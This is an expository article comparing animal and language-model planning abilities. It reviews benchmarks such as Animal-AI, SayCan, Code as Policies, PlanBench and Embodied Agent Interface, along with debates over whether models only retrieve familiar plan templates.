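All of this concerns navigation, which is only part of a multistage task. A rat crossing an arena does not have to open a drawer or free a hand. One test that goes beyond navigation is whether an animal can prepare for a need that differs from its present one. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that rats appear to fail this test while squirrel monkeys succeed.

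### The same objection to animals and language models

The objection that a system "only learned the pattern" predates language models. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons by reward and punishment and held that association was the basis of all behaviour. He chose the pigeon because it "can be made into a machine", according to *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025), which treats his work as a forerunner of AI.

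Vonk objects that the crows in these experiments relied on past rewards and did not represent the future. This closely resembles LeCun's remark that AI replays knowledge people have already built up. Researchers can answer both by setting a problem that past experience does not cover. This is easier with crows, since the researchers know what they taught the birds in the laboratory. A language model has been trained on a large part of the internet, so it is hard to be sure that a kitchen errand is new to it.

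If the associative explanation is correct, ravens can prepare for the next day without imagining it. That would also weaken LeCun's argument, because useful foresight would not always need the kind of predictive model he says AI lacks. His premise is safer if the birds do imagine the results, but it then rests mostly on crows and ravens. Anyone who credits ravens with planning because of their behavior should judge robots by their behavior too.

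### Language models in Animal-AI

Researchers have tested AI systems on imitations of these experiments. Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which a ball-shaped agent collects green and yellow spheres, which stand in for food, and avoids red ones. Its 900 tasks are divided into ten levels, which progress from reaching visible food and getting round walls to remembering hidden objects and using tools. More than 60 entrants competed on these tasks in 2019 without seeing them beforehand.

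Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, connected three vision-language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to the arena. Each model received an image and wrote a short script, for example to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. It then received another image and continued. The models tried each of 40 tasks, four from each level, three times. Fifty-nine children aged six to ten had already done the same tasks.

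The models completed some tasks in the two easiest levels and very few in the harder ones. The children did better at every level, and no model beat the ten best entrants from 2019 on any level. Those entrants had the advantage of having trained in the arena, but the children had seen only a two-minute video. Mecattaf and colleagues then gave the models a worked example on the three easiest levels, which made no notable difference overall.

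The set-up accounts for some of the gap between the models and the children. A model received no observations while its script was running, so it could turn halfway round and miss food it had passed on the way. It was also limited to 30 scripts per episode, while the children could adjust their movements continuously. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food but went just past it, which is a failure of control more than of planning.

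The comparison also has no animals in it. A model could lose to every one of those children and still beat a cat.

All three models date from 2024, and there seem to be no published Animal-AI results for GPT-6 Astra or any other leading model of 2026. The 2024 scores therefore don't show whether current AI is worse than an animal or whether newer models would pass.

### What "animal-level" can mean

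Abilities vary between species, and an animal that is good at one kind of task is not always good at another, so "animal-level planning" is not a single standard. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) gives the example of the woodpecker finch, which uses tools but did no better than finches that don't use them when the problem involved no tools. Similarly, a robot that matched a New Caledonian crow at getting a stone out of a tube might not match it at other tasks.

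The phrase is useful when it specifies one species, one task and the amount of practice. For example, someone could check the claim that a machine is "as good as a raven at saving a token overnight, after 35 rounds of training." But Lind's simulation roughly meets that standard with two simple update rules, and that is not enough reason to trust it with a task like fetching medicine. Matching an animal on a test therefore shows little about how a machine would do on other tasks unless it succeeds in the same way as the animal, and researchers do not yet agree on how the animals do it.

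A comparison with cats is especially vague. Cats are clearly good at moving through a cluttered room and landing on a narrow shelf, but it is much less clear whether they plan a long series of dependent steps.

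## Getting a physical plan from a language model by prompting

The simplest reply to LeCun is to ask a language model for a physical plan. A chatbot will explain how to change a tyre, and for the medicine errand it will write something close to the nine-action plan. Fridman suggested asking for ten steps, then ten for each of those, which extends this approach down to the movements of individual muscles.

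### Ten steps, then ten for each

Suppose LeCun's trip to Paris takes ten hours. Dividing it in this way gives:

| Levels | Steps at the lowest level | Average length of a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 100 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 36 seconds |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 36 milliseconds |

A three-level plan is about as detailed as careful written directions. In a six-level plan, each step lasts about as long as a single command to a robot's motors. Writing all six levels would take 111,111 prompts, which is well within a computer's capacity.

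LeCun answered that this works only down to the level of detail that words can describe, and only for familiar kinds of plan. In a new situation, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a model would have to "regurgitate the template". By that standard the Paris trip is an easy case, since the internet has plenty of advice on travelling between the two cities.

Later in the interview, LeCun argued more generally that each word a model produces has some chance of taking the answer off course, so the chance of a good answer falls exponentially with its length. He acknowledged that this treats errors as independent, which he called a "very strong" assumption. If it holds for the steps of a plan, and each step is right with probability *p*, all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a ten-step plan would be right 90% of the time, a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and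 a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way round this for one puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models that wrote out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues asked for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

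1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If *p* is 99% and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million rounds of voting, so the full solution has roughly a 99% chance of being error-free. The real system used a fairly small model and got every move right.

So a large number of steps doesn't by itself rule out Fridman's method. But the puzzle is much easier to plan than a trip to Paris, because Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what a step was, and Fridman wants the model to do that. Voting also removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the prompt doesn't mention that the taxi's door sticks, a thousand answers may all include the same pull that fails to open it.

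Li, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?*, tested whether language models can plan a movement down to the position of each body part. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 instructions for body movements. Each model first described the movement in steps, then chose a position for every body part from a list. An elbow, for example, could be straight, slightly bent or bent at 90 degrees. Software turned the choices into an animation of a human figure.

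Human raters gave GPT-4o's descriptions 4.68 out of 5. The models were much worse at choosing positions. With the best method of questioning, they agreed with a human answer key between 53% and 74% of the time. They had particular trouble with the upper arm, which can move in many directions. Some of the descriptions also had gaps. For example, one plan for checking a watch on the left wrist never moved the left arm into view.

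This supports LeCun's claim about words, at least for the models of 2024. However, language models can also write numbers and code, so they may not be limited to what sentences can describe. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra can specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, although it pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement.

### Matching free text to possible actions

Researchers had begun testing written plans two years before Fridman's suggestion. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of action, such as "walk", "open" and "grab". These actions, combined with the objects they apply to, gave 47,522 allowed steps. The researchers gave each model one example task with its plan, then asked it to plan 88 other household tasks.

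The researchers measured executability and correctness separately. A plan was *executable* if the simulator recognised every step and each step's preconditions were met. For example, the fridge had to be open before anyone took out the milk. To measure *correctness*, they asked ten people whether the steps would complete the task.

| Source of the plan | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 8% | 78% |
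| GPT-3, matched to allowed steps | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, free text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, matched to allowed steps | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Codex was an OpenAI model trained to write code. People judged most of both models' plans correct, but the simulator could not run most of them, often because of their wording. A model might write "open TV" when the simulator needed "switch on TV", or "microwave the chocolate milk", which matched no single action.

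Huang and colleagues fixed much of this by using a second language model to match each step the planning model proposed to the allowed step closest in meaning. They added the matched step to the plan before the planning model continued. They also chose an example plan similar to the task, so the prompt for applying lotion included a plan for shaving. These changes made far more plans executable but fewer correct. Some proposed steps, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, combined several actions and had no good match, and some plans ended too early.

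GPT-3's 78% does not show that it planned better than people, because the people had to build their plans from the simulator's limited actions, while GPT-3 could write anything. The raters also made mistakes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, sometimes only rephrased the task, turning "Go to sleep" into "Go to bed", and some raters accepted this as a complete plan.

These models planned from the name of the task alone, with no information about the particular house. Huang and colleagues assumed that other software could carry out steps like "grab cup".

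### Choosing steps that the robot can do

A few months later, Google researchers connected a language model to a real robot. Their system was SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested in an office kitchen. If someone reports a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help to a robot that has none. SayCan therefore lets the language model choose only from a skill library, and combines its choice with an estimate of what the robot can do at that moment:

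score of a skill = P(it is a useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × P(it will succeed, given the current state)

The first probability comes from the language model, Google's PaLM. SayCan presents the instruction and the steps so far as a conversation with a robot, and computes how likely PaLM would be to write each skill's description as the next line. The second probability comes from a separate network that takes the camera image as input. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so its output approximates the skill's chance of success.

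For example, suppose the robot is standing at the closed drawer with an empty hand, and the instruction is to bring the medicine. These probabilities are invented:

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the medicine | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Open the drawer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Go to the armchair | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Pick up the carton | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

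The language model gives a higher score to "take the medicine", but the robot can't reach the medicine yet, so "open the drawer" has the highest combined score. The robot opens the drawer, SayCan adds that step to the list, and the scoring starts again. Taking the medicine might now have the highest score, at 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The process ends when the highest-scoring option is "done".

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, both in a real kitchen and in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills. Three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction, and three judged whether the robot carried it out. Each judgment counted as a success if at least two of the three people said yes.

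| Test | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| All instructions, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| 15 long instructions, either kitchen | 73% | 47% |

Moving to the real kitchen barely reduced the share of correct plans but reduced the share of completed tasks much more. On the long instructions, most planning failures came from stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. SayCan also struggled with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model lowered correct plans to 70% and completed tasks to 61%.

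Without the estimate of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. The estimate helped most on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on the starting situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can it had to put on the counter. The full system planned seven of these correctly, while the language model alone planned only two. PaLM could predict how people usually fetch and carry things, but it had no information about what had already happened.

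SayCan had two other weaknesses. It listed a skill as done once the robot had tried it, so the list would include "take the medicine" even if the robot's fingers had missed the medicine. It also chose one skill at a time. At the counter, picking up the carton could score well even if the robot was on its way to a closed drawer and would arrive with its hand full. The formula accounted for this problem only if the language model's probability happened to reflect it.

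It did handle one problem of this kind. The one-armed robot had to fetch a bag of rice chips from a drawer and close the drawer afterwards. It took out the chips, put them on the counter, closed the drawer and picked the chips up again. That is a true multistage plan, although Ahn and colleagues had added a drawer example to the prompt.

### Writing the plan as a program

A list of steps can't easily express "keep trying until it works" or "ten centimetres to the left", but a program can. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave Codex a few instructions paired with short Python programs, then a new instruction, and ran whatever it wrote on a robot. The programs could call ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. An invented program in the same style might finish the medicine errand like this:

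```
if is_closed("drawer"):
    open_drawer()
while not in_hand("medicine"):
    grasp("medicine")
go_to("armchair")
hand_over("medicine")
```

The third line handles the missed grasp, which SayCan's list would not have shown. But it also makes the robot grasp at an empty drawer forever if the medicine is somewhere else.

Liang and colleagues also let Codex call functions that did not exist yet. Their software found the missing functions and asked Codex to write them, then did the same for any missing functions inside those. The process stops at functions that engineers have supplied, such as one that moves an object to a given place. This is Fridman's method applied to code rather than sentences. On 37 robot programming problems, it raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 81% to 95%.

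*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much success depends on those functions. It tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. Average success fell as the researchers replaced high-level functions with basic ones, such as finding an object in an image or calculating joint angles. With the basic functions, no model matched the programs that human experts wrote, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

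The comparison was unfair to the models in one respect, because the experts could test and correct their programs while the models had a single attempt. When Fu and colleagues gave the models their results and let them try again, they succeeded more often. The best system also pooled several answers and reused code from earlier successes. Although it used only basic functions, it matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks.

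### Whether the plans are remembered templates

LeCun's objection about templates is hard to test, because few household tasks are certain to be new to a language model. Familiarity with a task also wouldn't rule out planning, since we would normally say that someone who follows a known route to the airport has planned the journey.

It is more useful to test whether the model can change a familiar plan when the situation requires it. The simplest test is to change one fact in the prompt. If the drawer is already open, the plan should leave out the step of opening it, and if the robot has two arms, the plan should no longer require a free hand before the robot goes to the drawer. A model that only repeated templates would keep the usual steps. In stronger tests, the usual tool would be broken or missing, or the task would require tools that few people know, and people would be given the same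 problems for comparison.

Liang and colleagues made an early attempt at this with a simulated arm, coloured blocks and bowls. They varied whether the instructions, and details such as colours and positions, had appeared in the examples. They compared Codex with a language model that planned in words and with a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The table shows the success rates on their multistep tasks.

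| | Codex, writing code | Planning in words | Network trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions and details | 97% | 86% | 79% |
| Familiar instructions, new details | 98% | 88% | 37% |
| New instructions and details | 80% | 64% | 0% |

The trained network behaved much as LeCun's objection predicts, but the language models did not. They were less accurate on new instructions but still completed most of them, so they can't have been just copying whole plans from the prompt. These instructions were new only in the sense that they weren't in the prompt. Codex had learned from a huge amount of public code, and sorting coloured things into matching containers was surely not new to it. Liang and colleagues expected it to struggle with instructions unlike any of its examples, such as building a house from the blocks.

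Problems that require using objects in unusual ways are a harder test. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 1,600 such problems for *MacGyver* and found that people and language models both had difficulty, but in different ways. *CreativityBench* (2026) reports that ten newer models could often pick a plausible object to repurpose, but then failed to identify which part of it to use and why it would work.

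*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed models a picture of numbered objects and asked which they would need for a task, with "None" as a possible answer. Some pictures contained the usual tool in working order, and others contained a broken one, such as a cracked plunger. In others the usual tool was missing, and the model had to identify a substitute, such as a coin to turn a screw.

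| Situation | GPT-5 | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tool available | 90% | 92–96% |
| Tool may be broken | 37% | 90–94% |
| No usual tool, must improvise | 46% | 82–89% |

GPT-5 scored close to human level when the familiar answer was right but far below it when that answer was wrong. This is some of the best evidence for the template objection. The scores for broken tools can be misleading, though, because one small model got 56%, the highest of the 32 models, by answering "None" to almost everything.

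### Unfamiliar tools in a workable order

A newer, similarly named test, PhysTool-Bench, also covers the order in which tools are used. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond APIs*, built it from 2,510 tasks and 2,678 tools, with settings that include kitchens, farms and electrical workshops. Each picture shows about nine tools, and the task needs three of them on average. The instruction gives the aim without naming the tools, and the model must list the right ones in a workable order. An answer scores zero if it leaves out a tool, includes an extra one or gets the order wrong.

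Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 vision-language models, got 21.0% of the tasks exactly right, and GPT-5.2 got 10.7%. Gemini would have scored 32.1% if extra tools did not count as mistakes. It got 34.5% of tasks with two tools right, but only 0.5% of those with six or more.

Much of that collapse may come from errors compounding across steps, though Ma and colleagues take it as a sign that the difficulty lies in planning several steps. Gemini named a correct first tool about 56% of the time, however long the task was. If it chose every later tool equally well, it would complete 31% of two-tool tasks and 3% of six-tool tasks. That would account for most of the observed fall.

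Models replaced a tool they needed with another one far more often than they put the right tools in the wrong order. They made ordering mistakes less often than random choice would. Ma and colleagues examined 100 of Gemini's failures by hand. Of the tools missing from its plans, Gemini had correctly named 41% when asked simply to list everything in the picture, so it had recognised them but left them out. Another 37% were clearly visible but never recognised, and the remaining 22% were small or partly hidden. Of the tools Gemini wrongly added, 40% were not in the picture.

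One member of the research team also tried 100 of the tasks and got 38% right overall, and 75% right on the tasks they knew best. Ma and colleagues cite the 75% as evidence that the tasks have clear answers, but this person still disagreed with the answer key on a quarter of the tasks they knew best. Reasonable answers can fail to match the key. For preparing a wooden shelf, it requires a handsaw, a plane and a vacuum cleaner, so a carpenter who left out the vacuum cleaner because they planned to clean up later would score zero. Gemini models also helped to write and check the key, which may have favoured Gemini.

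The human scores also weaken the template objection. The person tested did much worse with unfamiliar tools, as models do, and nobody would conclude that people can't plan. The gap between 38% and 21% is real but modest, and it depends on one person's scores.

Language models can do more than reproduce whole plans, or they would not have completed 80% of Liang and colleagues' new instructions. The evidence better supports a weaker objection, that models up to mid-2026 relied too much on what an object is normally for, even though they recombined familiar steps well. All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they provide a baseline for current models but don't show how well those models plan.

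### What a good written plan is evidence of

A plan that people judge correct is good evidence that the model knows which steps a task usually needs and roughly how they fit together. That knowledge covers most of the upper rows of LeCun's Paris table. But human judges can miss a gap, so a program that checks each precondition is a stricter test of whether the steps are possible.

The wording of a plan gives little information about how the model produced it. A model may put "open the drawer" before "take the medicine" because it has predicted what would happen otherwise, or because thousands of written instructions have that order. Someone who follows LeCun in defining planning as predicting and searching will not accept even a good written plan as proof that the model planned.

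The robot must also be able to carry out the plan. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because its drawer skills failed when used in sequence.

Engineers still divide the work this way. In *LogLook* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chooses the next subgoal and describes it in a short phrase, and a vision-language-action model called π0.5 carries it out. *LogLook* compared two versions of the planner's memory and found similar success rates. In most of the episodes where only one version succeeded, the other failed because π0.5 failed to carry out a subgoal.

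## Whether the steps are possible and in a workable order

The best-known claim that language models cannot plan came from tests in which a program checks each plan. More recently, tests of this kind have also produced some of the clearest evidence that the newest models can.

### How a program checks a plan

The checker needs an initial state, a goal and a table of preconditions and effects like the one for the medicine errand. Researchers usually write these in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation. The checker first tests whether the initial state meets the preconditions of the plan's first action. If it does, the checker updates the state with the action's effects and does the same for the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the final state meets the goal.

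In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) give a plan credit only if every line is a properly written action, every action is possible when its turn comes, and the final state meets the goal.

Much of this research uses Blocksworld, a table with lettered blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions, which work like this:

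| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, nothing on X, hand empty | Hand holds X |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X on table, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X, nothing on Y | X on Y, hand empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, nothing on X, hand empty | Hand holds X, nothing on Y |

### Three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Planning researchers have used this problem since the 1970s because the obvious approach, finishing one subgoal and then the other, doesn't work.

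If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. But B is now underneath A, so the hand can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If the planner starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A. A is then at the bottom of a tower of three, and the hand can't reach it without taking B off C. In both cases, the planner has to undo the subgoal it has just achieved.

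The plan that works clears A, then puts B on C, and only then puts A on B. A checker would go through it like this:

| Action | Preconditions to test | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | C on A; A and B on table; hand empty |
| Unstack C from A | C on A, nothing on C, hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on table |
| Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on table; hand empty |
| Pick up B | B on table, nothing on B, hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on table |
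| Stack B on C | Hand holds B, nothing on C | B on C; A and C on table; hand empty |
| Pick up A | A on table, nothing on A, hand empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| Stack A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B, B on C; hand empty |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail immediately, because C is on top of A. A plan that stopped after four actions would meet every precondition but not reach the goal, because A would still be on the table.

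Subgoals can conflict in kitchen tasks too. SayCan's one-armed robot had to put down the chips it had just fetched to close the drawer.

The checker tests a plan against a written description of the kitchen, which may differ from the real one. If the description leaves out that a drawer sticks, a plan can pass the check and still fail when a robot carries it out.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

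Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University developed PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, in 2022. (Plan-Bench, with a hyphen, is a different test from October 2026.)

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested language models from 2023 and earlier on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved six problems and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34%. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 solved theirs. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still did not reach the goal when the researchers ignored every precondition and treated blocks as available even after something covered them.

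They then changed the names. In one version "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "hand empty" became "harmony". In another, the names were random strings. The table shows how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |

Renaming doesn't change the rules, so any plan that worked before still works once the new names replace the old ones. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. A language model that worked from the stated preconditions should also cope with the renaming, but one that relied on how people usually write about stacking blocks would lose the familiar wording it depended on. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this reliance "approximate retrieval" and takes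 GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on the renamed problems as evidence that it was retrieving instead of planning. His test is a more controlled way to check LeCun's template objection, because it changes only the wording of a problem.

The test isn't perfect, because most people would also find it harder to work out when they may "feast" a block, and that wouldn't mean they had lost the ability to plan. However, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the misleading version even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. If GPT-4 could have used the translation, its score should have returned to about 34%.

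### Proposing plans for an outside checker

Kambhampati divides planning into two parts. One is knowing which actions exist, what they require and how people usually go about a task. The other is combining the actions so that they don't interfere with one another. He argues that language models are good at the first part, and that people mistake it for all of planning when nobody will test the plan step by step, as with a plan for a wedding.

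In 2024 he concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but can still be useful to a system that does. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose combining a language model with an outside checker in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. The checker goes through the plan one action at a time.
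3. If the plan fails, the checker's error message goes into a new prompt. For example, it might state that the hand can't pick up A because C is on it.
4. The model writes another plan, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried this with GPT-4 on problems it had failed, with a limit of 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems in an average of 3.7 rounds, and 35 of 50 problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. It solved only 5 of 50 when the problems used misleading names.

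Any plan this loop produces is valid, at least according to the checker's description. But the loop isn't guaranteed to produce one, because that depends on what the model generates.

The model's share of the credit is debatable. The checker finds faults but never proposes a step. In the three-block problem above, a program that chose at random among the possible actions would find the six-action plan once in 216 attempts on average, so it would have about a 7% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. GPT-4 did far better on problems of similar size. The error messages helped, but its suggestions must have been much better than random guesses.

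Kambhampati and colleagues also had GPT-4 check its own answers to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. This made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct answers it had given. They are wary of human checkers too, because a person who keeps pointing out mistakes until the plan looks right may be doing the planning without realising it.

### Reasoning models since 2024

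In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems with their original names, 52.8% when the names were misleading, and 37.3% when they were random. Earlier models had scored close to zero on the renamed versions.

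However, it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that an outside checker improved the results of o1 models too.

Those scores are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with conventional planning programs on 360 problems written for the study. The problems are of eight types, including Blocksworld, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The language models had no tools, and the planning programs had up to 30 minutes per problem. A program called VAL checked every plan. The comparison now includes a model from 2026, and the table shows how many problems each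 system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won one of the tracks at the 2023 International Planning Competition, on problems with ordinary names and almost matched it on problems with random ones. Gemini's results varied a lot by type of problem. It solved all 45 problems of one repetitive type, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of the 45 about rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

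Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had some help from memory, but this probably doesn't explain its score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types even with random names. If its score had depended on recognising them, it should have done much worse on the other four types. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group after the renaming.

The reasoning also shows that the model often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, as most people probably would. In the three-block problem, this method gives the six-action plan even if the model doesn't notice that the subgoals conflict. So a high Blocksworld score can come from knowing a good method and applying it carefully, with little search.

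Applying a method carefully over many steps is still an achievement. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes valid plans for up to 477 blocks. The longest valid plan that Corrêa and colleagues report, from GPT-5, had 1,729 steps. If GPT-5 had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, as in the earlier illustration of LeCun's argument, a plan that long would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5 must have made far fewer errors, or corrected them along the way.

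Conventional planners still need much less computing power, often taking seconds on a single processor, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Conventional planners are also better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require.

In the newest study of renaming, Debnath and colleagues used an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. They replaced a quarter of the names at a time in the same 40 Blocksworld problems.

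| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The overall fall is large, but the small rise at the end means little because there were only 40 problems. The best language models are no longer unreliable planners, though Debnath and colleagues describe language models in general that way, citing work from 2023. Complete renaming reduced the number of problems Qwen solved by about 41%, but in Corrêa and colleagues' tests it reduced GPT-5's by 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%.

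Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan by themselves was a reasonable summary of GPT-4. It is hard to defend for Gemini 3.1 Pro, unless reasoning models count as something other than language models. Valmeekam and colleagues treated o1 as a new kind of system, and LeCun similarly doesn't count systems that search as "pure" language models. The case for an outside checker is easier to defend, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker would have trouble telling its valid plans from its faulty ones.

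### Household actions

Household instructions, unlike Blocksworld problems, don't come with a complete list of rules, so a planner has to work out what "bring me my medicine" requires. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) divided this work into four tasks and tested 18 language models on each separately. The examples here come from the medicine errand.

| Task | What the model must write | Example |
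|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The goal in formal terms | Medicine is with the person |
| Subgoal decomposition | A series of intermediate states | Drawer open, then medicine in hand, then medicine with person |
| Action sequencing | A series of actions | Go to drawer, open it, take medicine, go to armchair, hand it over |
| Transition modelling | Preconditions and effects of actions | Taking the medicine requires an open drawer and an empty hand |

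The study used two household simulators, VirtualHome, which Huang and colleagues had used for their early tests, and BEHAVIOR. Tasks averaged 8.8 steps in VirtualHome and 14.6 in BEHAVIOR. The models received the objects and their states as text, so they didn't have to recognise objects in images, and every valid action succeeded.

In BEHAVIOR, o1-preview's action sequences completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% for GPT-4o. The checker also sorted the errors into types, and the table shows how often the main ones occurred in BEHAVIOR, with examples from the errand.

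| Error | Example | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Reaching for the medicine without ever opening the drawer | 36% | 6% |
| Wrong order | Closing the drawer, then reaching in for the medicine | 9% | 0% |
| Impossible action | Trying to open the counter | 1% | 2% |
| Invented object or action | Looking in a medicine cabinet that isn't there | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o mostly left steps out and rarely invented anything. Li and colleagues think this is partly because people don't write down what is obvious. When the task was to serve a meal, every model made "chicken on the table" the goal, but the correct goal was "chicken on the plate". People say "put the chicken on the table" and take the plate for granted. Models also confused steps with goals. For a task about getting a drink, GPT-4o included an open freezer in the goal, so a planner that followed it would have to end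 with the freezer open.

The ranking of the models depended on the simulator. In VirtualHome, o1-preview completed 65% of the tasks, behind GPT-4o at 72%. About 12% of o1-preview's plans there used objects or actions that did not exist.

The results for transition modelling suggest a weakness in Kambhampati's loop. When o1-preview wrote the preconditions and effects for BEHAVIOR, a conventional planner could use them to find a plan 89% of the time. But its rules scored only 69.5 out of 100 for how well they matched those of human experts. Li and colleagues warn that a plan based on a model's rules may not work in the actual environment. A checker that used the same faulty rules would still approve such a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues would have people review the rules first, which is practical for a few dozen actions but could take a long time for a whole house.

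### The 2025 challenge

The same four tasks made up a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the best entries from the 58 teams with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special preparation. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VirtualHome | Winner, VirtualHome | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BEHAVIOR | Winner, BEHAVIOR |
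|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | 37.8 | 65.4 | 85.4 | 99.6 |
| Subgoal decomposition | 71.3 | 78.7 | 59.0 | 97.0 |
| Action sequencing | 67.6 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 98.0 |
| Transition modelling | 45.1 | 100.0 | 58.1 | 100.0 |

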